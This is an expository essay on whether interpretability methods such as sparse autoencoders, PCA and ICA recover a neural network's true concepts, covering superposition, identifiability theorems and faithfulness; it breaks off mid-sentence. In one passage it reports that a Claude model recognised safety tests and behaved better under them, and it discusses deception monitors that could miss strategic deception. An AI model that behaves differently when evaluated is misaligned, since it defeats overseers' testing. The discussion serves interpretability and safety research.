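# Whether concept extraction methods recover the true internal concept structure of neural networks

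## What concept extraction methods do

Concept extraction is a family of techniques for describing what happens inside a neural network. A researcher records the numbers that the network computes between input and output, breaks them into simpler parts, and tries to work out what each part stands for, such as French text or a dog's snout. The techniques belong to interpretability, the study of why machine learning networks behave as they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes breaking the numbers into parts as the first of three steps in reverse engineering a network. The second is to form a hypothesis about what each part does, and the third is to test it. If the first step goes wrong, the hypotheses and tests will be about the wrong parts. It therefore matters whether the parts were already in the network or the method partly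 created them, which researchers still dispute.

### Activations and directions

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies and adds them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple non-linear rule, and passes on a new list. A language model does this for every word or piece of a word in the text. The list that one layer produces for one input is called an activation, and each number in it comes from one hidden unit, or neuron.

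An activation with d numbers is also a vector, an arrow in d-dimensional space. For example, (3, 4) is an arrow that reaches three units across and four up, and its length is 5. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1. Here, "direction" means a vector of length 1. The same arithmetic applies to large language models, which have thousands of dimensions per layer.

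Researchers mostly compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6.

### Two hypotheses about how networks store concepts

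In this literature, a concept, which many papers call a feature, is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent internally. Most extraction methods assume that a network encodes each concept as a direction, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as the sum of the directions of all the concepts present in the input, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. The activation for a French contract would be roughly a "French" direction plus a "legal" direction, plus directions for whatever else the text contains. The network may need a very non-linear calculation to detect that a text is legal, since only the last step, from concepts to activation, has to be linear.

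It is an open question how much of a network the hypothesis covers. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, in which all concepts are. They cite work showing that the strong version fails for some models.

The other hypothesis is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can use these directions if it can still work with some interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up traces of the others. Interference does little harm when concepts are sparse, with each absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five concepts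 in two dimensions. When the concepts were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three concept directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If one concept is present with strength 2, the readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. If all three concepts are present with equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero. The activation is also zero when no concept is present, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

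Researchers gave up interpreting networks one neuron at a time largely because of superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. They had found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition would make this unavoidable, since each concept couldn't have its own neuron. Concepts would have to lie along directions that span many neurons, and a method would have to find those directions.

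However, polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts are each represented by a separate neuron, rotating both concept directions by 45 degrees makes the neurons polysemantic, even though the directions remain orthogonal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. In 2026, some researchers returned to defending neurons as units of analysis.

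### One equation, different constraints

Given the two hypotheses, finding concepts becomes a problem of factoring. Write x for an activation. The task is to find a dictionary D, whose columns are directions d₁, d₂ and so on (the atoms), and a code z, a list of coefficients giving the amount of each atom, so that

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The dictionary stays fixed for all inputs, while the code changes from one activation to the next.

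Several separately developed methods fit this form. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main techniques for image networks all look for the D and z that minimize the squared difference between x and Dz over a sample of activations. They differ in the constraints they put on D and z. Independent component analysis (ICA), which is not on the paper's list, has the same form with its own constraint.

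| Method | Constraint on the code z | Constraint on the dictionary D |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | One coefficient is 1, all others are 0 | None; each atom is the centre of a cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | Atoms at right angles to one another |
| ICA | Coefficients statistically independent of one another | Classically, as many atoms as dimensions |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative coefficients | No negative entries |
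| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Few non-zero coefficients, computed by a small network | Atoms of length 1, usually far more of them than dimensions |

These constraints determine what kinds of concepts each method can extract. K-means allows only one atom per code, so it must assign a picture of a dog on a beach to a single concept. PCA gives the smallest possible reconstruction error for a given number of atoms, but it follows variation. Fel and colleagues note that it could miss the dog's head in a set of dog pictures, because the head is in all of them. NMF can only add atoms, not subtract them, so its atoms tend to look like parts of things. It also requires non-negative activations, so for most networks researchers use a relaxed form that constrains only the code to be non-negative. ICA provably finds the underlying sources if they are independent, but concepts may well not be independent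 ("French" and "Paris" surely occur together).

PCA and classical ICA are also limited to as many directions as there are dimensions, so under superposition they cannot have an atom for every concept. Sharkey and colleagues call this a key reason the field moved to larger, sparse dictionaries.

Reconstruction error alone does little to show which constraint is right. Fel and colleagues applied three of the methods to a late layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. The relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The share of coefficients equal to zero differed far more, at none for PCA, 44 per cent for NMF and 95 per cent for k-means. PCA and NMF thus decomposed activations quite differently despite having similar errors.

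### Methods that start from labelled examples

Unlike the methods in the table, supervised methods start with a concept that a person has chosen. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, fitted to predict a label such as "this text is in French". Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced for image networks, use the same idea. To find the direction for "stripes", researchers collect activations for pictures with stripes and for random pictures without them, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction is the vector at right angles to the boundary between them.

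When the concept is known in advance, supervised methods often work better than an SAE. Barez and colleagues cite several comparisons in which these methods were better at detecting concepts and at steering, which means changing a network's behaviour by altering its activations along a direction. But somebody has to supply labelled examples for every concept, so these methods can't find concepts nobody thought of. A successful probe is also weaker evidence of what a network has learned than it seems. Shi and colleagues note that many properties can be read off linearly even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

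Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that the two families are more alike than they seem. They compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which force a network's decision to pass through a list of human-labelled concepts. Both methods learn a set of directions and combine them in non-negative amounts. Concept bottleneck models learn these directions from human labels, while SAEs learn them by reconstructing the network's activations.

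### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs belong to what Sharkey and colleagues describe as the most popular family of unsupervised methods, and most of the dispute over true concepts concerns them. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It has two halves:

Encoder: z = σ(Wx + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a table of learned weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a rule σ that turns most of the results into zeros. This produces the sparse code z. The decoder multiplies each atom by its entry in z, then sums the results and adds a fixed offset c to produce the reconstruction x̂. Each unit of the SAE, or latent, consists of an atom (a column of D) and a rule for when it is active (a row of W, its offset in b, and σ).

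In the original recipe, training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large sample of activations:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the coefficients, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in whole-number jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. The atoms are fixed at length 1 because otherwise the SAE could shrink every coefficient and lengthen every atom to match, which would lower the penalty without increasing sparsity.

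The penalty has a side effect of its own. It pulls down the coefficients of latents that ought to be active, so the SAE understates how strongly they are present. Later designs mostly change how the zeros come about:

- ReLU, the original, sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for the rest.
- TopK keeps the K largest values for each activation and sets all others to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the same budget to a whole batch of activations, so that some can use more latents than others.
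- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to rebuild the activation without help from the atoms outside it.

Much of the appeal of SAEs is practical. Older dictionary methods usually search for each activation's code, whereas an SAE computes it in one pass, and Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million latents for the language model GPT-4. SAEs also reconstruct activations well. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that they did so more accurately than variants of NMF at the same sparsity on four large vision models.

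### A worked reconstruction, and what the loss leaves out

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its SAE has three atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the rows of W equal the atoms and all offsets are zero. For the activation x = (3, 5), the encoder first computes 3, 5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. A TopK SAE with K = 1 keeps only the largest value, 5.8, so the code is (0, 0, 5.8). The reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), and the squared error is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36.

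The code (3, 5, 0) would reconstruct x exactly, but it uses two atoms instead of one. Under the original loss, the better code depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the two-atom code has a loss of 0.8 and the one-atom code has a loss of 0.36 + 0.58 = 0.94, so the two-atom code is better. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 4.0 and 3.26, so the one-atom code is better. If the first axis really is "French" in this network and the second really is "legal", raising λ is enough to make a single atom for "French legal text" the better answer, although the network has not changed. Shi and colleagues describe the same pressure in full-sized SAEs, where one latent for a combination of two properties uses less of the sparsity budget than a separate latent for each.

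The usual score for a reconstruction is explained variance, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic tests for SAEs, defines as

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (variance of x)

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction. If the average squared error over a data set were 0.36 and the variance of the activations were 12, the explained variance would be 1 − 0.36/12 = 0.97.

High scores can mislead even about reconstruction. Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and in some networks a single direction accounts for almost all of the variation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance. They rebuilt the dominant direction nearly perfectly but missed 33 per cent of the variance in all the other directions combined. For both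 figures to hold, the dominant direction must carry about 99.9 per cent of the total variance.

A more basic limit is that neither term of the loss measures whether the SAE has found the network's true concepts. An SAE scores well by rebuilding activations from few atoms, and any recovery of the concepts is a by-product. The AI safety company Conjecture acknowledged this in an early report on the method. Its researchers made artificial activations from known directions and were slightly surprised to find that a plain SAE recovered those directions. They also found that when the sparsity penalty was too small, an SAE could reach a low reconstruction error and still recover the directions poorly. Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained 71% of the variance in synthetic data but missed nearly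 all of the rarer concepts. So even if an SAE rebuilds a real network's activations from a few atoms, we need another reason to think that those atoms are the network's concepts.

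## What a faithful extraction would have to achieve

Whether an SAE's atoms are a network's concepts depends partly on what makes a concept the network's own. Researchers use "true concepts" to mean at least three things, and a method can recover one without recovering the others.

### Three meanings of "true concepts"

Suppose a program draws rectangles, choosing each width w and height h independently and at random between 1 and 10. We train a small network to compute the perimeter from the picture and to classify whether the rectangle is wider than it is tall. Suppose that after training, one layer has two neurons, whose activations are w + h and w − h. The next layer doubles the first activation to get the perimeter and checks whether the second is positive.

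The factors that generated the data are width and height. The network computes with their sum and difference. A person would probably sort the same pictures into big rectangles, squares, and tall thin ones. All three descriptions are correct, but they have no concept in common.

Causal representation learning aims to recover the hidden factors that generate data, and studies when an algorithm can do so. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) applies this approach to neural networks by treating concepts as hidden random variables and activations as an unknown function of them. But a network need not store these variables directly. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's activation is a linear mixture of the generating concepts' log-posteriors, which are the logarithms of each concept's probability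 given the text so far. On this account, the activation for a contract holds the network's evidence that the text is legal. One condition is that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts are present, so the theorem doesn't cover ambiguous text.

Human categories are the easiest target to test against because people can label them. Earlier tests on image networks scored a concept by how well the pixels behind it overlapped with object parts that people had marked. *FaCT* (2025), which proposes another way to evaluate concepts, objects that these tests assume every concept should match a marked part. A variable like w + h would score badly on such a test even though the network uses it.

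The opposite mistake is to credit a network with a human category that it doesn't use. A linear probe can predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model, with over 97 per cent accuracy. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against concluding that BERT therefore "has" parts of speech. They cite work in which similar probes also fitted random labels, and a finding by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the network relied on that property.

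When researchers ask whether SAEs find a network's true concepts, they mostly mean the variables the network computes with. Of the three targets, this is the hardest to check because nobody has a list of those variables.

### The ur-explanation and two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the fullest account of this target in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They defend what they call the explanatory view, which holds that a network that generalises to new inputs has learned internal structure, and that this structure is an implicit explanation of why the network gives the outputs it does. The "ur-explanation" is the idealised version, an account of the network's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of its learned structures. It consists of computations over representations, so if one exists, interpretability has something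 definite to find.

For what counts as a representation, they adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if

- it carries information about the property, so that a probe could read it;
- the network uses that information, so that removing it makes performance worse;
- it can misrepresent, so that patching in the pattern from another input makes the network treat this input as if it had the property.

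Ayonrinde and Jaburi then define explanatory faithfulness. Let xᵢ be the network's activation at layer i, and sᵢ the activation that an explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that sᵢ matches xᵢ at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs. A table listing the network's two answers for every rectangle would be behaviourally faithful to the network above, but it would give no values for the hidden layer.

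Many claims of faithfulness concern the network's behaviour. *FACE* (2025), an extraction method for image networks, adds a constraint to non-negative matrix factorisation that keeps the network's predictions from the reconstructed activations close to its predictions from the originals. The paper describes this as ensuring "the faithfulness of discovered concepts". The constraint is useful because it stops a method from discarding small parts of an activation that strongly affect the output. But the network could give the same predictions from a reconstruction whose atoms play no separate role in its calculations.

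### Does matching activations fix the concepts?

Explanatory faithfulness is a stricter standard, but it isn't clear that it is about concepts either. Take a rectangle 3 wide and 5 tall, for which the hidden layer's activation is (8, −2). One explanation is that the layer holds a sum of 8 and a difference of −2:

(8, −2) = 8 × (1, 0) − 2 × (0, 1)

Another is that it holds a width of 3 and a height of 5, each along its own direction (leaving aside the convention that atoms have length 1):

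(8, −2) = 3 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1)

In the second explanation, the next layer adds the width to the height and doubles the result, then subtracts the height from the width. Both explanations give the right activation at every layer for every rectangle, so both are perfectly faithful under the definition. Matching activations determines the vectors but not how to divide them.

In any network, if a dictionary D and code z reconstruct an activation, then so do the dictionary DA and the code A⁻¹z, for any invertible matrix A, because (DA)(A⁻¹z) = Dz. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about autoencoders, including non-linear ones. Requiring the code to be sparse rules out most of these alternatives. But sparsity is the researcher's assumption, and whether it leaves only one answer is a separate mathematical question, known as identifiability.

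An even simpler way to satisfy the definition is to record all of the network's arithmetic for each input. This record matches the activations exactly but mentions no concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss this "straightforward explanation" and reject it as neither concise nor illuminating. That seems right, but the rejection then depends on conciseness, because layer-by-layer agreement cannot rule the record out.

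Harding's criteria don't settle the matter either, because width, height, the sum and the difference each meet all three in the rectangle network. A probe can read width as half the total of the two neurons. Replacing width with its average would make the perimeters wrong. And adding 3 × (1, 1) to the activation gives (11, 1), which makes the network treat the rectangle as 6 wide and 5 tall.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that ur-explanations are well defined, and add that they are unique. They adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, associated with Hilary Putnam, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories were not approximately true. They argue first that networks generalise so well that their representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at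 every layer, and those activations meet Harding's criteria under intervention, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation not to roughly match the ur-explanation.

The argument gives some reason to believe that there is structure to find, but no reason to believe that it is unique, because no step rules out a second explanation that succeeds equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. The argument is also applied to two different questions, first whether representations match the world and then whether an explanation matches the network. The rectangle network generalises perfectly, and not by luck, even though neither width nor height has its own neuron.

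Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the two descriptions of the hidden layer are one explanation in different coordinates. The ur-explanation would then be unique, but if "width and height" and "sum and difference" are the same explanation, it does not come with a unique list of concepts, which is what most people wanted from uniqueness.

Rival explanations also turn up in trained networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every subnetwork, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had on average 536 consistent interpretations, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron in a way that fits the neuron's activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that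 responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

When they repeated the exercise on other small networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpretation. It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, so a network trained on many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The counts also slightly overstate real disagreement, since two subnetworks that differ by one connection count as different.

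Human researchers have run into the problem without any exhaustive search. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with two teams that studied the same task and published explanations of the same model that seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between such explanations by virtues such as simplicity and success on new data. Simplicity may not be enough by itself, because different measures of it can rank explanations differently, and Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

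### Looking for concepts in the weights

The rectangle network still computes, in an intuitive sense, with the sum and the difference. The next layer uses the first neuron for one job and the second for the other. Anyone could see this from the weights, without looking at any rectangles.

Independent component analysis, applied to the activations, would instead return width and height, because those vary independently in this data set. If someone gave the same network a different collection of rectangles, in which the sum and the difference varied independently, the analysis would return the sum and the difference.

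The blog post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* turns this intuition into a requirement. It proposes that true concepts should be a property of the network's weights, and that a researcher should be able to recognise them without the full data set. Toy models of superposition meet this requirement because their weights visibly line up with the concept directions, but SAEs might not. Suppose someone trains a language model without any Wikipedia text, then trains an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE will probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, because that helps to compress the activations. According to the post, the format is still not one of the model's concepts, because nothing in training would have led the model to set aside a direction for it.

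In the proposed test, someone tries to distinguish five real SAE latents from five invented ones with similar properties. They may use the weights and a single prompt, but not the data set. If nobody can tell which are real, the latents may reflect the data more than the network. The post argues that defenders of SAEs should provide this extra evidence, but doesn't claim that SAEs would fail the test. A preliminary result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is encouraging for the general idea, because it shows that a latent's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

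The requirement is a good one, but it may not identify a unique set of concepts. In the rectangle network, the next layer reads only two directions. A layer in a language model feeds many later components, which may read many overlapping directions, and the weights do not necessarily determine a single short list of them.

### Four claims inside method-independence

Much work on concept extraction is based on the hope that any sound method would find the same concepts in the same network. This assumption, method-independence, combines four claims that can fail separately: the concepts exist before anyone extracts them, there is one correct set, a method can recover that set from activations, and the result covers everything the network uses.

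Existence is the weakest of these. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the claim that features are the fundamental components of networks as a core working assumption of the field. The failure of one method would not refute existence, since the concepts might have a form that the method cannot represent. The evidence against existence would be stronger if, for every method, invented directions predicted the effects of interventions as well as extracted ones did. It would also count against existence if every accurate description of a network were about as long as a record of its arithmetic.

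Refuting uniqueness would require two incompatible sets of concepts that both meet every criterion researchers are willing to state. Méloux and colleagues have come close to this for explanations of very small networks, under commonly used criteria. A defender of uniqueness can always add another criterion, such as visibility in the weights, which is fair if there is an independent reason for it. A defender could also claim only that one set is correct at a given level of precision, since a coarse and a fine description could both be right.

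Disagreement between training runs is weaker evidence against a single correct set of concepts than it seems. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs differing only in their random initialisation shared as few as 30 per cent of their latents, and concluded that the latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list. They may be right, but the runs would also disagree if there were one correct set and SAEs were bad at finding it.

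In the simplest failure, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), two concepts always occur together in the data, and no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The claim that a method recovers a network's true concepts therefore fails, for a given method and data set, if a rival set of concepts provably fits as well as the true one, or if the method achieves its objective perfectly on a network with known concepts and still misses them. Sometimes more varied data solves the problem, but other cases need a different kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings that look alike and weigh the same. One is magnetised, and only a magnet can tell them apart.

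A dictionary is incomplete if it leaves out any part of an activation whose removal changes what the network does. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that dictionary learning leaves a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". This makes it doubtful that current SAEs are complete, though the error matters only to the extent that the network relies on what is in it. Even a complete dictionary could be unintelligible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about "alien concepts", which a network depends on but people could not understand even with help, and a complete dictionary would have to include them.

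### The instrumentalist reply

A realist about concepts accepts the existence claim and usually the uniqueness claim too. An instrumentalist holds that a decomposition only needs to help people predict and control the network. Joshi and colleagues compare this view to constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory should get observable events right and need not describe what lies behind them.

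It is hard to say how many researchers hold each view. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classified five papers and found that three treated representations as human constructions and none took the realist position. However, one person did all the coding, and five papers are too few to describe a field. Even a reliable count of researchers' views would not settle what networks contain.

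Google DeepMind's team takes an instrumentalist approach. It has moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a real goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0 per cent of certain safety tests, but had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for "being evaluated" from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than an SAE, and the work did not require a full list of the model's concepts.

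The team also used proxy tasks to judge SAEs. It expected probes built on SAE latents to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. It still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for. An instrumentalist can accept both conclusions without deciding whether the latents are real.

The reply's main drawback is that it removes a reason to expect success to continue. As Joshi and colleagues argue in their rebuttal, a proxy task is informative about new situations only if it picks out something that also matters there. Google DeepMind acknowledges this danger with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

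The blog post about weights describes a subtler version. Suppose an SAE trained on a model's play in two strategy games finds a latent for strategic deception, but the model has no such concept. Its deception comes from a broader concept of power dynamics, and the cases in those games happened to cluster together. A monitor built on the latent would work in those games but miss deception elsewhere that came from the broader concept. The instrumentalist also can't infer from a concept's absence in the dictionary that the network *lacks* it, because that inference requires the dictionary to be complete.

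One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning research around near-term impact steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The post doesn't abandon understanding, and it counts discovering a goal that someone else has hidden in a model as a good proxy task.

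Joshi and colleagues take a position between these two, arguing that evidence can establish the structure that all equally good explanations share, but not which entities exist. How much structure a researcher needs depends on the task. A linear classifier works equally well with any invertible linear remixing of the concepts. For example, "perimeter above 20" is w + h > 10 in one description of the rectangle network and a sum above 10 in the other. Steering may require only the right group of directions, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual concepts. Someone who wants to raise the rectangle network's perimeter output without affecting its shape output has to move along the sum direction, because moving along the width direction can change both outputs.

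## When recovery of the true concepts can be proved

Proving that a method recovers the true concepts requires assumptions about how concepts combine into activations. The concepts are identifiable if only one dictionary satisfies these assumptions, in which case a method that finds a dictionary satisfying them perfectly has found the right one. If two quite different dictionaries satisfy them, more data of the same kind will not determine which is right.

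### Why a good fit is not enough

As in the rectangle network, replacing a dictionary D with DR, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the reconstruction error unchanged if the codes are multiplied by R⁻¹. Some choices of R are harmless because they only reorder the atoms, rescale them or flip their signs. To exclude all the others, an identifiability theorem needs a condition that the true dictionary and codes meet but those alternatives do not.

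The ambiguity is worse if concepts can combine in non-linear ways. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied attempts to learn a representation with a separate coordinate for each factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. They proved that, even with unlimited data, two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, while the factors' distribution stays exactly the same. Any process that generates images from the true factors therefore has an equivalent that generates the same images, equally often, from the scrambled ones. A method that uses only the images cannot learn a representation with a separate coordinate for each factor in both sets.

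For example, two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance form a round cloud when plotted against each other. The cloud looks the same after a rotation, but each new axis mixes both factors. For other distributions, one can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice among six methods, and good models could not be identified without labels. However, the theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors. Most concept extraction methods also assume that activations are linear in the concepts. This assumption rules out the scrambled versions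 that require nonlinear stretching, but not a plain rotation of Gaussian factors.

### When independence is enough

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) apply two classical theorems to concept extraction. They assume that K factors z generate each image and that the network's activation is Dz, where D is an invertible K × K matrix. A method identifies the factors if it recovers them up to order and scale.

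- PCA does so if the factors are uncorrelated, their variances are all different, and their directions in activation space are at right angles and of length 1.
- ICA allows any invertible D, but the factors must be fully independent, and at most one of them can be Gaussian.

The rectangles show why the conditions matter. Width and height vary independently between 1 and 10, so they have equal variances. The covariance of w + h and w − h is Var(w) − Var(h), which is zero, so the sum and difference are uncorrelated too, and PCA cannot tell which pair is the true one. ICA can, because the sum and difference are not independent. If the sum is close to 20, for example, the difference must be close to 0. But if width and height were Gaussian with equal variances, the sum and difference would also be independent, and ICA would fail as well.

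Correlated concepts cause a more basic problem. Both methods return uncorrelated outputs, so if wide rectangles also tend to be tall, neither can return width and height. Leemann and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns in its data had dark backgrounds. Explaining the mistake requires separating darkness from jack-o'-lanterns, which is difficult for these methods.

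Both theorems also concern the factors that generated the data. As with the rectangles, these may differ from the variables that the network computes with.

### Using how concepts change an image

Leemann and colleagues handle correlated and Gaussian factors by replacing assumptions about the factors' distribution with assumptions about their effects on an image. Under disjoint mechanisms, small changes to two different factors never alter the same pixels in a given image. For example, one factor might control a bird's wings and another its head. The looser condition of independent mechanisms lets factors affect the same pixels as long as their patterns of change, written as vectors, are at right angles.

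Researchers do not have access to the process that generated real photographs, so the proofs also assume that the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into an activation, is "faithful". A faithful encoder preserves all the factors in a linear form and does not respond to pixel changes that no factor could produce. Under this assumption, researchers can compute how each candidate concept responds to each pixel and search for a set of concepts whose responses are disjoint or at right angles.

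If the mechanisms are disjoint and the encoder is faithful, this search identifies the factors no matter how strongly they are correlated. The right-angle version also requires the relative sizes of the factors' effects to differ between at least two images. Otherwise, a sky divided into left and right halves could equally well be divided into upper and lower halves.

On two artificial data sets, each designed to meet one condition but not the other, each criterion recovered the factors perfectly where the theory predicted it would and failed where the theory did not. A harder test used pictures of coloured shapes with two correlated factors and four kinds of trained autoencoder. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether each extracted concept predicts exactly one factor and each factor is predicted by exactly one concept. The disjoint criterion did best in 11 of 12 comparisons. Its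 largest gain was from 0.497 to 0.641, or 29 per cent. In the remaining comparison, it lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.556.

In a small classifier, ICA scored 0.652 and the disjoint criterion 0.369 when the factors were uncorrelated. When the factors were moderately correlated, ICA scored 0.311 and the disjoint criterion 0.392. The assumptions are thus useful, but the scores on trained networks are far below the perfect recovery in the theorems. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases do not strictly meet their conditions. A classifier in particular seems unlikely to be a faithful encoder, since its training does not require it to preserve factors that do not affect the label.

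### More atoms than dimensions

All of these theorems assume that there are no more concepts than dimensions. Under superposition there are more, so one activation can have several codes even if the dictionary is known.

Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and the activation (2, 1). Two non-negative codes with two active atoms reconstruct it exactly:

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(2, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2

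The coefficients add up to 3 in the first code and to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, in the second. An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the coefficients, therefore favours the second code whether the network combined the first and second concepts or the first and third. Counting active atoms does not identify the correct code either, because both codes have two.

A code is unique if no other equally sparse code gives the same activation. If two different codes with m active atoms each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m atoms that adds up to zero. This is impossible if the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent atoms, is greater than 2m. In the example the spark is 3, so only codes with a single atom are guaranteed to be unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that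 computing the spark is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice for large dictionaries.

The spark condition is also too weak for real data. If someone draws 4,096 atoms at random in 768 dimensions, the spark is almost certainly 769, so codes with up to 384 atoms are unique in principle. But SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and two very different codes may give almost the same activation. Theorems that allow for error therefore need stronger conditions, and two are standard.

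A dictionary's mutual coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its atoms. Every code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms is the sparsest for its activation, and minimising the L1 penalty finds it. In the example μ is 0.71, which again allows one atom. The guarantee is weak for dictionaries of realistic size. The Welch bound implies that 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms, while an SAE of this size might use 40.

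The restricted isometry property concerns whole groups of atoms. It requires that, for every sufficiently sparse code z,

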